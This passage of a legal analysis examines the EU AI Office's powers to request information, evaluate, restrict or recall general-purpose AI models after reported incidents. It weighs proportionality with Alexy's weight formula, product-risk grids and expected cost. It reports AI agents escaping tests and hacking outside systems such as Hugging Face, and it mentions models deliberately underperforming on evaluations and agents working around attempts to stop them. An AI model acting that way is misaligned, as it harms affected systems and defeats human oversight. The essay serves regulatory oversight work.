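Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already talking to both companies on 31 July. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal letters under the new powers, each titled "Simple request for information" (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. Most of these companies had not been in informal contact with the AI Office, so OpenAI and Anthropic may not have been among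 them.

On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for AI companies to get their models under control. He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was already testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

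In October, Euronews reported that the AI Office had found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and had sent both companies formal requests (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). It had some reason to doubt that it knew of every case. OpenAI's agents had also escaped from a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report that the AI Act required about the incident (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

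On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a formal investigation could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

### From an expert alert to a fine

The Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models are in Articles 90 to 94 and 101 of the AI Act. Some of them apply only to models with systemic risk, which in the Act means a large-scale risk arising from the capabilities of the most advanced models. A full case could run as follows:

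1. **Alert.** The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, warns the AI Office. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel needs reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at Union level or meets the criteria for a model with systemic risk. A simple majority of the panel must approve the alert, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.
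2. **Information request.** The Commission demands documents or answers under the European Commission's *Article 91*. It must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect or misleading replies.
3. **Evaluation.** If the replies are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets it demand access, including to source code.
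4. **Structured dialogue.** The AI Office may talk to the company before it demands information, access or measures. If a company offers to reduce a systemic risk in talks about measures, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter.
5. **Measures.** The Commission can request compliance, mitigation (such as better filters), a restriction, a withdrawal or a recall.
6. **Fine.** The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. They can punish a breach of the Act, a misleading answer, a refusal to give access or a failure to carry out a requested measure.

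The Commission can request information without an alert, and it can fine a company for a breach without first requesting measures. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares the binding commitments to those in EU competition law, where a company can end a case by promising to change its behaviour. This is an attractive alternative to a suspension for an authority that doubts its evidence. But the promise has to be specific enough to check, and "we will improve the isolation of our tests" would be too vague.

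The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets testers evaluating a model demand the same access as the company's own employees, including to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They can also make the company switch off any logs that would record what they do. A regulator with these powers can hardly justify a long suspension by saying that only the company knows how the model works.

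Article 94 gives companies the procedural rights in the EU's general regulation on product checks. The authority must state its exact grounds and give the company at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent. Before fining a company, the Commission sends it preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to answer. The Court of Justice would probably review a request for measures less strictly than a fine, as it would with the AI Office's orders on chatbots.

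The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, as the Digital Services Act does, if the matter is urgent and there is a prima facie infringement. These measures can include keeping a model off the market, and the order needs no fixed end date. Read literally, the regulation allows interim measures only before the Commission opens formal proceedings, so opening proceedings against OpenAI could remove the quickest way to stop one of its models.

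A company could also challenge the legal basis of this emergency power. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the Act, which allow it to set arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for cases that may end in a fine. An order that keeps a product off the market is hard to describe as either. If a court accepted this argument, it could annul the order on that ground alone.

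### The wording of Article 93

Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request measures "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission can request mitigation only if an evaluation has given rise to a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at Union level. This condition does not apply to a request to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

On a literal reading, the Commission needs more evidence to demand a filter than to demand a recall. Lawmakers are very unlikely to have wanted that, but it makes sense in one case. If a company refuses to hand over any documentation, it may have to leave the market even though nobody has been able to evaluate its model. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, supports this explanation because it presents restriction, withdrawal and recall as ways to enforce a company's obligations.

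If the Commission wants to recall a model because it is dangerous, the proportionality test would require it to show that mitigation would not protect people equally well. It can rarely show this without having evaluated the model, so the test largely makes up for the lack of an explicit evaluation requirement. In an emergency, other good evidence, such as the company's own incident report, could take the place of an evaluation. The lack of an explicit requirement is useful then, because a full evaluation might take weeks.

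No court has yet interpreted "serious and substantiated concern". The word "substantiated" rules out mere conjecture, which the judges in Pfizer also rejected, and "concern" suggests that the Commission does not have to prove that harm will occur. This would be close to the standard in Artegodan, which required solid evidence that raised reasonable doubts about a medicine. The concern must also be about a systemic risk at Union level, so a fault that endangers a few users would not be enough.

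Article 93 also uses the word "requests". If a company refuses one, the Commission can fine it, but the article does not let the Commission itself remove the model, as a national authority can remove an unsafe AI system. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined at most €600 million. If it earned several billion a year in the EU, it might prefer to pay the fine rather than comply, at least for a while.

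### Whether the Act covers internal tests

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act therefore "very clearly doesn't apply" to such testing. He called it a stretch to argue that an agent's escape from a test counts as the company putting it into service. An anonymous Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, so on this view the Act covers the July incident. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

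The text of the Act partly supports both sides. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent on the open internet is operating in those conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not fit an accidental escape well. The Commission's better argument is Article 55, which requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. That duty would mean much less if everything before release were exempt.

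The Commission told Soares that the duty applies from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told her that experts have not reached a consensus, because the Act is a product law built around the moment a company places something on the market. The dispute matters less if the company sells the same model, because the Commission could then treat the escape as evidence about a product on the EU market.

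Even if the Commission is right about the Act's scope, a recall might fail the suitability test. Withdrawing a model from European customers would not stop its developer from testing it in California, and would not have protected Hugging Face. A recall would be suitable if the model behaved the same way for customers, or perhaps as pressure on a company that refused to make its tests safe. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company can also say it has shut down the model and is using a different one. He suggested requirements aimed at the cause, such as limits on internet access until the company has solved its safety problems. These would be milder than a recall and would do more to prevent another escape.

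### What the companies have promised

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary set of commitments that companies can use to show they comply with the Act. The Code requires each company to decide in advance how much systemic risk it will accept. The company must define levels of risk, usually in terms of what a model can do, and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests.

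A company may develop, sell or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must first reduce them to an acceptable level. It can add safeguards and assess the model again or, if necessary, restrict, withdraw or recall it. It must also reassess the risks after a serious incident. These rules resemble the German idea of residual risk, except that the company itself decides which risks are acceptable.

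This difference makes the Code a weak limit on risk, but it could still help an authority defend a restriction. Suppose a company has written that it will not offer a model that can break into well-protected networks unless its safeguards withstand expert attacks. If testers then get past those safeguards within a day, the company can hardly call a restriction excessive, because its own rules would have required one.

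### How much testing the AI Office may demand

Testing is a burden, so the AI Office also has to justify the evaluations it requires. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) explains how it could do so. Nine of the 22 authors worked at the AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity.

On their account, an evaluation is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk in question. They propose four criteria for judging this:

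- **Realistic:** the test reflects real conditions, such as incomplete information and people who make mistakes.
- **Sensitive:** it can detect meaningful changes in performance, which it cannot do if every model passes or every model fails.
- **Specific:** it measures abilities that matter for the harm in question.
- **Rigorous:** it follows the standards of measurement science, so that the results are valid and reliable.

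An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation provides at least as much information for a smaller burden. The burden includes money, computing power, staff time and intrusions such as access to sensitive parts of the model. In the balancing step, the regulator asks whether the burden clearly outweighs the information gained. The regulator may expect more of a large company than of a small one, and more when a model seems dangerous.

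Mougan and colleagues illustrate this with the risk that a criminal uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in publicly available software. They compare three existing benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks:

| Benchmark | The test | Burden | Value of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Testers point the model to the parts of the code where they have planted flaws | Low | Failure is reassuring; success is only a weak sign of danger |
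| BountyBench | The model does a wider range of tasks in conditions closer to those of human experts | Higher, with several systems to set up | Testers can see at which stage a model fails |
| CyberGym | The model has to find and exploit many more, and more varied, flaws | Highest | The most realistic and statistically reliable |

All three can be necessary, because each offers a level of information that neither of the others provides with fewer resources. Choosing among them is therefore a matter of balancing. The paper suggests working in tiers. The regulator would start with the test that takes the fewest resources and stop there if the model clearly fails, since a model that cannot exploit a flaw it has been shown is unlikely to find one by itself. If the model succeeds, the regulator would move on to harder tests until it is confident enough in its estimate of the risk.

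The paper acknowledges that nobody yet has a good way to measure how much information a test provides or to weigh it against the burden. Stopping after a low-burden test can also be a mistake. A model may fail because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time, and some models might deliberately do badly. The failure is reassuring only if the testers made a serious effort to get the model to succeed.

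### Applying the method to a suspension

A test provides information, whereas a suspension is supposed to prevent harm. The burden also falls on different people, because the company bears most of the cost of a test but its users bear much of the cost of a suspension. Even so, an authority can compare possible restrictions in the way that Mougan and colleagues compare benchmarks. Suppose an AI agent would otherwise help criminals carry out 100 break-ins a month, and the authority has these options:

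| Measure | Break-ins prevented | Monthly cost to the company and users |
|---|---|---|
| Better filter | 70 | €2 million |
| Block on users in certain countries | 60 | €10 million |
| Access for verified customers only | 90 | €15 million |
| Full suspension | 100 | €80 million |

The block by country fails the necessity test because the filter prevents more break-ins at a lower cost. Among the other measures, each harsher one prevents more break-ins, so the test rules out none of them and the authority has to choose by balancing. Moving from verified access to a full suspension would prevent ten more break-ins for an extra €65 million, or €6.5 million per break-in. That would be excessive if a typical break-in cost its victim €100,000, but not if one of the ten could shut down a hospital network.

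Working up through tiers is riskier with restrictions than with tests. A regulator that starts with a cheap benchmark usually loses only a little time. If agents are already attacking hospitals and the regulator starts with a warning, people may die before it suspends them. When the harm would be fast and irreversible, it can make sense to suspend the agent first, for the few days a good test takes, and relax the measure if the results are reassuring. If the damage is slow or easy to repair, the regulator should start with the milder measure.

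The paper also suggests giving less weight to burdens that a company has brought on itself. For example, a company might have built its service so that nobody could turn off the agent's internet access without shutting down everything else. It could not rely fully on the burden of a total shutdown, at least if it had had time to build a separate switch.

### The British tests of GPT-6 Astra

On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute (2026) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. Both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The institute had hardened the network and planted no way in. It had also switched off the models' safeguards and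 used no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

By the four criteria, this is good evidence of a dangerous ability. The test is specific to attacks on company networks, and it clearly separated the new models from the older one, although it can no longer measure progress. It is less realistic because most large companies have people or software watching for intruders. The setup error makes the test somewhat less rigorous but does not account for the result, since both models also did original security research during the attack.

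The British institute's results could not by themselves support a request for mitigation under Article 93, because such a request requires an evaluation under Article 92 and the institute did not carry out its tests for the Commission. But the Scientific Panel could use the results in an alert, and the AI Office could repeat the test in its own evaluation. If the AI Office got similar results, the ability would be serious and well documented.

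It is harder to establish whether the model OpenAI sells, which has its safeguards on, endangers anyone. The AI Office would have to find out how easily users can get round the safeguards, whether criminals could steal the model, and whether its agents attack outside systems without being asked. The July incident is relevant to the last point, although OpenAI had reduced the safeguards then too. If testers could reliably get the released model to carry out such attacks, the "serious and substantiated concern" would probably exist, and the Commission could demand stronger safeguards or limit hacking functions to verified security teams. To order a recall, it would also have to show that these measures were not enough and take into account the defenders who would lose a tool for finding flaws in their own networks.

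### Halting an agent in practice

A company can switch off a chatbot on its own servers, but an agent may have started programs on other companies' machines, obtained passwords or passed work to other agents. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues that stopping an agent in one place may therefore leave its activity running elsewhere. A capable agent may also work around attempts to stop it. An order to "suspend the agent" could therefore fail the suitability test unless it also covers the accounts, passwords and cloud servers the agent uses.

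Perez had two language models from different laboratories classify some 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. In about 80% of the 1,213 cases he kept, nobody had stopped the system, though a stop would not have helped where the harm was over in a moment, as with a single false answer. Where someone could have stopped the system, informational, economic and societal harms mostly continued for lack of legal authority or an institution to use it, while agents and physical harms mostly continued for lack of technical means. The finding about agents matters more here, because legal power does not enable a regulator to halt an agent without the technical means to do so.

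Perez compares agents with older machines. Anyone may press the red button on an escalator, and doing so is usually safe. A chemical plant has to shut down in a certain order, because cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause an accident. Stopping an agent abruptly can also cause harm. If an agent is halfway through moving a hospital's patient records to a new system and stops at once, doctors may find some of the records in neither place. An authority should therefore ask the company how to bring the agent to a safe halt, and allow time for that unless the agent would do more damage in that time than an abrupt stop would.

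He also surveyed 40 laws and other instruments on AI in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding rules on stopping a system, and none fully explained who coordinates the halt, what evidence to preserve and when the system may run again. He proposes that companies should have to maintain a way to stop an agent at every point where someone can halt it, and that authorities should be able to give emergency orders to the cloud companies whose machines it runs on. If a cloud company can cut off one group of agents within minutes, an authority has less reason to suspend every agent the developer sells.

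An order under Article 93 could deal with some of this by requiring OpenAI to stop new tasks at once, finish or reverse the ones already running, cancel the agents' passwords and keep the logs that investigators need. It could then allow the agents to return in stages, first without internet access and later with it, as they pass agreed tests.

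## A worked example of a small and uncertain chance of catastrophe

Unlike with break-ins, an authority has no past cases to count when a catastrophe has never happened, so much depends on how it weighs the risk. The following example and its figures are invented. A company sells a general-purpose AI model that can explain much of the work of making a dangerous virus. Experts' best estimate is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone will use it to start an epidemic that kills a million people. Their evidence is weak, because it consists of a few tests of the model's knowledge and a lot of guesswork about what terrorists would do. Suspending the model would cost the company and its users 300 million euros a month.

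A suspension is suitable if it removes the danger while in force, and necessary if no filter would protect people equally well. If it meets both tests, the outcome depends on balancing.

### Alexy's weight formula

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that courts have no rational standards for balancing and therefore do it arbitrarily or out of habit. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy wanted to show that it can be rational. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, expressed the structure of a balancing judgement in a "weight formula":

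Wᵢⱼ = (Iᵢ × Wᵢ × Rᵢ) / (Iⱼ × Wⱼ × Rⱼ)

The letter i stands for the principle that a measure restricts, here the freedom of the company and its users. The letter j stands for the principle that the measure serves, here the protection of life. The other symbols mean the following:

- **Iᵢ** is how severely the measure interferes with freedom.
- **Iⱼ** is how severely the protection of life would suffer without the measure.
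- **Wᵢ** and **Wⱼ** are the abstract weights, meaning the importance of each principle apart from the case at hand.
- **Rᵢ** and **Rⱼ** are the reliability of the assumptions on each side.
- **Wᵢⱼ** is the result, the weight of freedom in this case. Above 1, freedom prevails and the measure is disproportionate. Below 1, the measure stands. At exactly 1 there is a tie, and balancing does not settle the matter.

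Alexy rates an interference as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4), and uses the same numbers for abstract weights. He rates the reliability of assumptions as 1 if they are certain or reliable, 1/2 if they are plausible and 1/4 if they are merely not evidently false. One of his examples is a German judgment on compulsory health warnings for tobacco. The warnings interfered only lightly with producers' freedom, while the health risks of smoking were serious, so the result was 1/4 and the warnings were clearly justified. He considers a total ban on tobacco products a serious interference.

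By that comparison, a full suspension of the imaginary model is also serious and scores 4. Its reliability is 1 because the authority knows that the company will lose its market. The epidemic also scores 4, but weak evidence reduces this to 4 × 1/4 = 1. If the abstract weights are equal, the result is 4/1 = 4 and the suspension is disproportionate. A short suspension would still be disproportionate if it were rated as only moderate, because the result would be 2. A light restriction, such as a filter on questions about viruses, scores 1 and produces a tie. Alexy argues that a constitutional court should leave the choice to the legislature in a tie, and a court might give an authority similar room.

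The formula can also be used to infer from a court's decision how serious it considered an interference. Germany's Constitutional Court upheld the criminal ban on cannabis although it considered the evidence that the ban was necessary only "maintainable", which Alexy counts as 1/2. Even a serious danger to public health then scores no more than 2, so the court cannot have regarded the ban as worse than a moderate interference. By the same reasoning, an authority would need reliable evidence before imposing any measure on the AI model that counts as a serious interference, however many people might die, and this requirement is hard to reconcile with the precautionary principle.

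Different abstract weights could change the outcome. Alexy accepts that the right to life weighs more in the abstract than general freedom of action. If life gets a 4 and the freedom to conduct a business a 1, the epidemic scores 4 × 4 × 1/4 = 4 and ties with the suspension. If business freedom gets a 2 instead, the suspension scores 8 and fails again. García-Yzaguirre, in *Abstract Weight Revisited*, describes abstract weight as a priority between two principles that does not depend on the intensity of the interference in the case. The authority therefore could not justify a 4 for life by citing the million deaths, which it has already counted under Iⱼ.

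### Nine steps instead of three

The three-step scale puts the loss of a million lives and the loss of a company's main product in the same class. Alexy also offers a finer scale, which divides each step into three. Its values double at each step, from 1 for a very trivial interference to 256 for a very serious one, and the serious range begins at 64. To illustrate the extremes, he imagines a court sentencing someone to life imprisonment for throwing a cigar stub into the street.

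On this scale the epidemic scores 256 × 1/4 = 64. If the authority places a temporary suspension at the bottom of the serious range, the two sides tie and the authority may suspend the model. Harsher measures need better evidence. With ratings that an authority might reasonably choose, the requirements would be:

| Measure | Rating | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension for a few weeks | 64 | Not evidently false |
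| Suspension with no end date | 128 | Plausible |
| Permanent withdrawal | 256 | Reliable |

This pattern is sensible and resembles how European courts have treated temporary and open-ended measures. But it depends on refining only one of the two scales. Alexy mentions that an authority could refine the reliability scale as well. If that scale also had nine steps, from 1 down to 1/256, the weakest evidence would reduce the epidemic's score to 1, the same as that of the most trivial interference.

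In *Principios formales*, Alexy (2014) later split the formula's reliability factor into two, one for facts and one for legal and moral assumptions. If both are at their lowest, their product is 1/16, which he says almost completely destroys even the strongest reasons. The epidemic would then score only 16, a moderate harm. The second factor should be 1 here, because the doubt is about whether the epidemic will happen, not how bad it would be.

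The formula has no separate variable for probability. Reliability measures how good the evidence is, and an authority can have excellent evidence that a danger is small. The simplest solution is to rate the reliability of the statement "without a suspension, there will be an epidemic". But then chances of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 both score 1/4, the lowest value on the scale. A wild conjecture would get the same score unless someone first excluded it as purely hypothetical, as the judges in Pfizer required.

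### The EU's grid for dangerous products

Authorities that check consumer products use a table to rate risks. The older version is in the guidelines of *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/417*. Its successor, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173*, has applied since 13 December 2024 and keeps the method. An authority describes step by step how the product could hurt someone, rates the severity of the harm from 1 to 4, and multiplies the probabilities of the steps.

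The 2019 guidelines give the example of a hammer with a weak head. The head breaks at some point in the hammer's life (1 in 10), a piece flies at the user's upper body (1 in 10), hits the head (1 in 3) and strikes an eye (1 in 20). The combined probability is 1 in 6,000. The authority then looks up the level of risk, which for the two highest levels of severity is as follows:

| Probability over the product's lifetime | Severe injury (level 3) | Possibly fatal harm (level 4) |
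|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Serious |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | High | Serious |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Medium | High |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Low | Medium |
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Low | Low |

Level 4 covers any harm that could be fatal, so one death and a million deaths fall in the same column. The number of people exposed does not affect the rating either. A product with a 1 in 2 million chance of killing each user counts as low risk, even if 400 million people use it and the expected number of deaths is 200.

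For the AI model, the result depends on which event the authority puts into the table. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths means 1,000 expected deaths a year, or a yearly risk of about 1 in 8 million for each of the world's roughly eight billion people. If the event is one person's death and the model stays on the market for a year, the risk is low, whereas the 2019 guidelines rate a folding chair with a 1 in 6,000 chance of taking off a finger as a high risk. But if the event is "this model causes an epidemic", the probability is 1 in 1,000 and the risk is serious.

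*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) shows that this problem affects AI risk assessments in general. The chance that a single chatbot conversation causes harm is usually tiny, but the chance that at least one conversation causes harm during the year may be large. For the imaginary model, the epidemic is the better choice of event. The Commission designed its table for goods such as toys and tools, which fail one at a time, whereas an epidemic would kill many people at once, including people who had never used the model.

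The 2019 guidelines leave the number of people exposed out of the table's probability, but partly compensate by telling authorities to consider it when they choose a measure. If very many people use a product, even a risk below "serious" may require quick action. A product that could kill may also need a change even if an accident is extremely unlikely, such as a bottle whose fastening could come loose and choke a child. Under the guidelines, there is "no automatic link from risk to action", and proportionality always applies. Authorities therefore cannot use the table alone to decide whether to suspend the model.

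Authorities sometimes do not need the table, because the current rules have them presume a serious risk if the company has indicated one or has voluntarily recalled the product. Under such a rule, an authority would have much less to assess if an AI company had publicly described its own model as a serious danger to life.

### Expected cost

A third method multiplies the size of a harm by its probability and compares the result with the cost of preventing the harm. The 1,000 expected deaths a year are about 83 a month. To compare them with lost revenue, the authority has to put a monetary value on preventing a death. At an assumed 5 million euros per death, a month's suspension prevents expected harm worth about 417 million euros and costs 300 million in lost revenue. By this measure, the suspension is worth its cost, since the benefit is about 117 million euros greater.

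If the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000, a month's suspension prevents about eight expected deaths, worth 42 million euros, and costs seven times as much. The other methods react much less to this tenfold change:

| Method | Yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 | Yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Alexy, three steps | Suspension fails, light restriction ties | Same |
| Alexy, nine steps | Temporary suspension ties | Same |
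| Product table, counting the epidemic | Serious risk | Borderline between serious and high |
| Product table, counting one person's risk | Low risk | Low risk |
| Expected cost | Suspension worth its cost | Suspension costs seven times its benefit |

Small changes in the assumptions can reverse this result, and an authority can calculate where that happens. With these costs, a suspension's expected benefit exceeds its cost if the yearly chance of catastrophe is above roughly 1 in 1,400. At the original estimate of 1 in 1,000, the cost would exceed the benefit if the authority valued a life at less than 3.6 million euros, or if more than about 28% of the danger moved to a rival's model.

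The calculation also helps compare measures. Suppose a filter would remove 80% of the danger for 30 million euros a month. It would prevent 333 million in expected harm. The full suspension would prevent another 83 million but cost another 270 million, so the filter is clearly the better choice. If the probability were 1 in 10,000, the filter would prevent 33 million in expected harm and still just be worth its cost. Alexy's three-step scale also supported a light restriction, though for a different reason.

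A simple calculation of expected harm treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths the same as 1,000 certain deaths. Many people would consider the first worse, because an epidemic on that scale could overwhelm hospitals and governments and cause further deaths. If the authority can estimate those further deaths, it should include them in the calculation. It could also give extra weight to very large disasters, but would have to say so openly. Gasiola and colleagues call the low score that expected risk gives to extreme but improbable harms a "blind spot".

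### Suspending in order to test

So far the authority has had to act on its best estimate. Now suppose that a month of testing would reveal the truth, which is either a yearly chance of 1 in 500 or practically none. The two are equally likely, so the average is still 1 in 1,000. If the test shows 1 in 500, each further month of use carries expected harm of 833 million euros and the authority should keep the model suspended. If it shows practically no danger, the model can return. Over a year, the options compare as follows, in billions of euros:

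| Decision | Cost of lost use | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model available all year | 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Suspend it all year | 3.60 | 0 | 3.60 |
| Test while it stays available, then suspend if necessary | 1.65 | 0.42 | 2.07 |
| Suspend it during the test, then continue if necessary | 1.95 | 0 | 1.95 |

Suspending the model for a month of testing and then deciding is 1.65 billion euros better than halting it for a full year. Nearly all of this gain comes from the test. If testers can examine the model while customers use it, suspending it for that month adds only 0.12 billion euros, the same small margin as before. Mougan and colleagues count any disruption of a model's deployment as part of the burden of an evaluation. The AI Office could therefore justify a suspension for testing only by showing that the danger during that month warrants it, or that the test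 cannot work while the model is running.

A real test would make mistakes. If it wrongly cleared one dangerous model in five, suspending the model for the test would cost about 2.5 billion euros on average, still much less than a year's halt. The halt becomes the better choice only if the test misses more than about 56% of dangerous models. Even a mediocre test can therefore be more useful than a long suspension without one, provided the authority knows roughly how often the test fails.

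When the average chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, the value of a test depends on what it might find. If the possible answers are 1 in 5,000 and practically none, the test cannot justify a suspension, because even the worse result means expected harm of only 83 million euros a month, far below the 300 million that a suspension costs. It could still justify a cheaper filter. Suppose instead that there is a 1 in 20 chance that the true figure is 1 in 500, and otherwise practically no danger. The average is the same, but the test is very valuable. Testing while the model stays available costs about 207 million euros over the year, compared with 465 million for suspending it during the test and 500 million for doing nothing.

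An authority should therefore ask its experts for the range of risk they consider plausible as well as their best estimate. If they are unsure whether a model is very dangerous or harmless, a test may show which it is, but a suspension for testing is much harder to defend when they agree that the danger is small.

### Proposals for using such methods under the AI Act

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but it does not explain how to combine them. Teichmann points out in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that it also sets no numerical limits for harms to fundamental rights. Several legal scholars have tried to fill the gap, mostly to help decide how strictly the Act should regulate a system, but their methods could also help decide whether to suspend one.

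Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, proposed borrowing a framework from climate research. It covers the source of a danger, how many people are exposed to it, how vulnerable they are and how others respond. For the imaginary model, these would be the information it holds about viruses, the number of people who might catch one, their health, and the filters and vaccines available. Novelli and colleagues would then use Alexy's test to check whether the Act's restrictions on a system are grossly disproportionate to the values at stake. They suggest this approach could be used to work out the Act's detailed rules, let companies contest a high-risk classification, and help organisations manage the risks of the systems they use.

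*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) divides the assessment into two steps. The assessor first estimates the size of the risk from its likelihood and severity, then weighs it against the system's benefits. Its example is software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. Separating the steps is also useful when considering a suspension, because it stops an authority from quietly lowering its estimate of the danger when a product is popular.

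Under the 2026 proposal by Gasiola and colleagues, an assessor would consider the expected risk without regulation, the benefits of the system's purpose, the reduction in risk that regulation would bring, and also the burden of regulation on companies and regulators. They recommend assessing severity first and estimating probability only for systems that could do enough harm. They read the Act this way because some of its bans depend on how badly a practice interferes with people's rights, however rarely the harm occurs. The imaginary model would clearly meet such a severity threshold, but the authority would still need a probability to choose between a filter and a suspension.

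Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking" if companies may choose how to estimate probability. A company could then use only past events. Since no epidemic has happened, it would report a probability of zero and have a reason not to collect data that might show otherwise. An assessor who starts from a reasoned estimate and revises it as evidence comes in would not get zero merely because the event is new. Requiring estimates under several definitions, as they suggest, would make this manipulation visible. An authority could manipulate its figures too, so it should meet the same requirement when it orders a suspension.

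### The objection of false precision

Alexy warned that the numbers only illustrate judgements. He did not think anyone could measure an interference with a right on a continuous scale, and he thought it was sometimes difficult even to distinguish light, moderate and serious interferences. The legal scholar Thomas Riehm objects that Alexy's scales are not transparent and that the calculation breaks basic rules of arithmetic. *On Apples and Oranges*, a comment on an article by Niels Petersen, discusses whether the three grades only rank interferences or also measure the distances between them.

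The distinction matters because multiplication depends on the distances between the steps, not only their order. Numbering the steps 1, 2 and 3 would express the same ranking as 1, 2 and 4. But the same weakly evidenced epidemic would then score 3 × 1/4 = 3/4, less than a light restriction at 1, and the authority could not even order a filter. Alexy doubles the numbers because he thinks the power of a right grows faster than the severity of the interference. That reason supports increasingly large steps, but it does not show that a serious interference is exactly four times as weighty as a light one.

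Expected cost is measured in real units, so its arithmetic is sound, but its inputs may be poor. If experts' estimates range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, the benefit of a month's suspension is between about 4 million and 4 billion euros. Reporting it as 417 million would suggest more precision than the estimates support. Some harms also have no obvious price. In its impact assessment for the AI Act, the Commission concluded that it could not express effects on fundamental rights in money.

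Refusing to calculate also has a drawback, because people then weigh the same things out of sight. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act required companies to reduce the risks of high-risk systems "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, traced this wording to the rules on medical devices, under which the Commission had excluded economic considerations. Some consultants advised manufacturers to put their cost analysis in a separate document.

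The Commission's 2019 guidelines for consumer products offer a more honest way to handle doubtful figures. An assessor repeats the calculation with higher and lower values to see whether the result changes. In one example, a candle's decorative seeds could catch fire and fill a home with toxic smoke. The risk is still rated serious even if the chance of someone inhaling the smoke is fifty times lower than first assumed, so the authority can rely on the rating without knowing the exact figure.

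The same check gives a less secure result for the imaginary model. A suspension is no longer justified if the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, and no expert could tell those two apart on the available evidence. The authority should publish the tipping point of 1 in 1,400 and explain why it believes the true figure is higher. A court applying manifest-error review would probably accept either a suspension or a refusal to suspend. The case for the filter is much stronger, since at 80% effectiveness it is worth its cost at any yearly chance above about 1 in 11,000.

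## Where the test may lead to too little action

The filter on the invented virus model was easy to defend because it imposed little burden. In harder cases, the only reliable measure imposes a heavy burden and nobody knows how likely the harm is. An authority that compares burdens and benefits may wait for better evidence until people have died. An aviation regulator estimated such a risk and let the product stay in use. A second disaster followed three months later.

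### The estimate for the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a new Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, so software called MCAS kept pushing the nose down. Few pilots knew that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of the flight manual with the approval of the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Eight days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that did little more than remind pilots what to do if the aircraft's tail controls moved by themselves.

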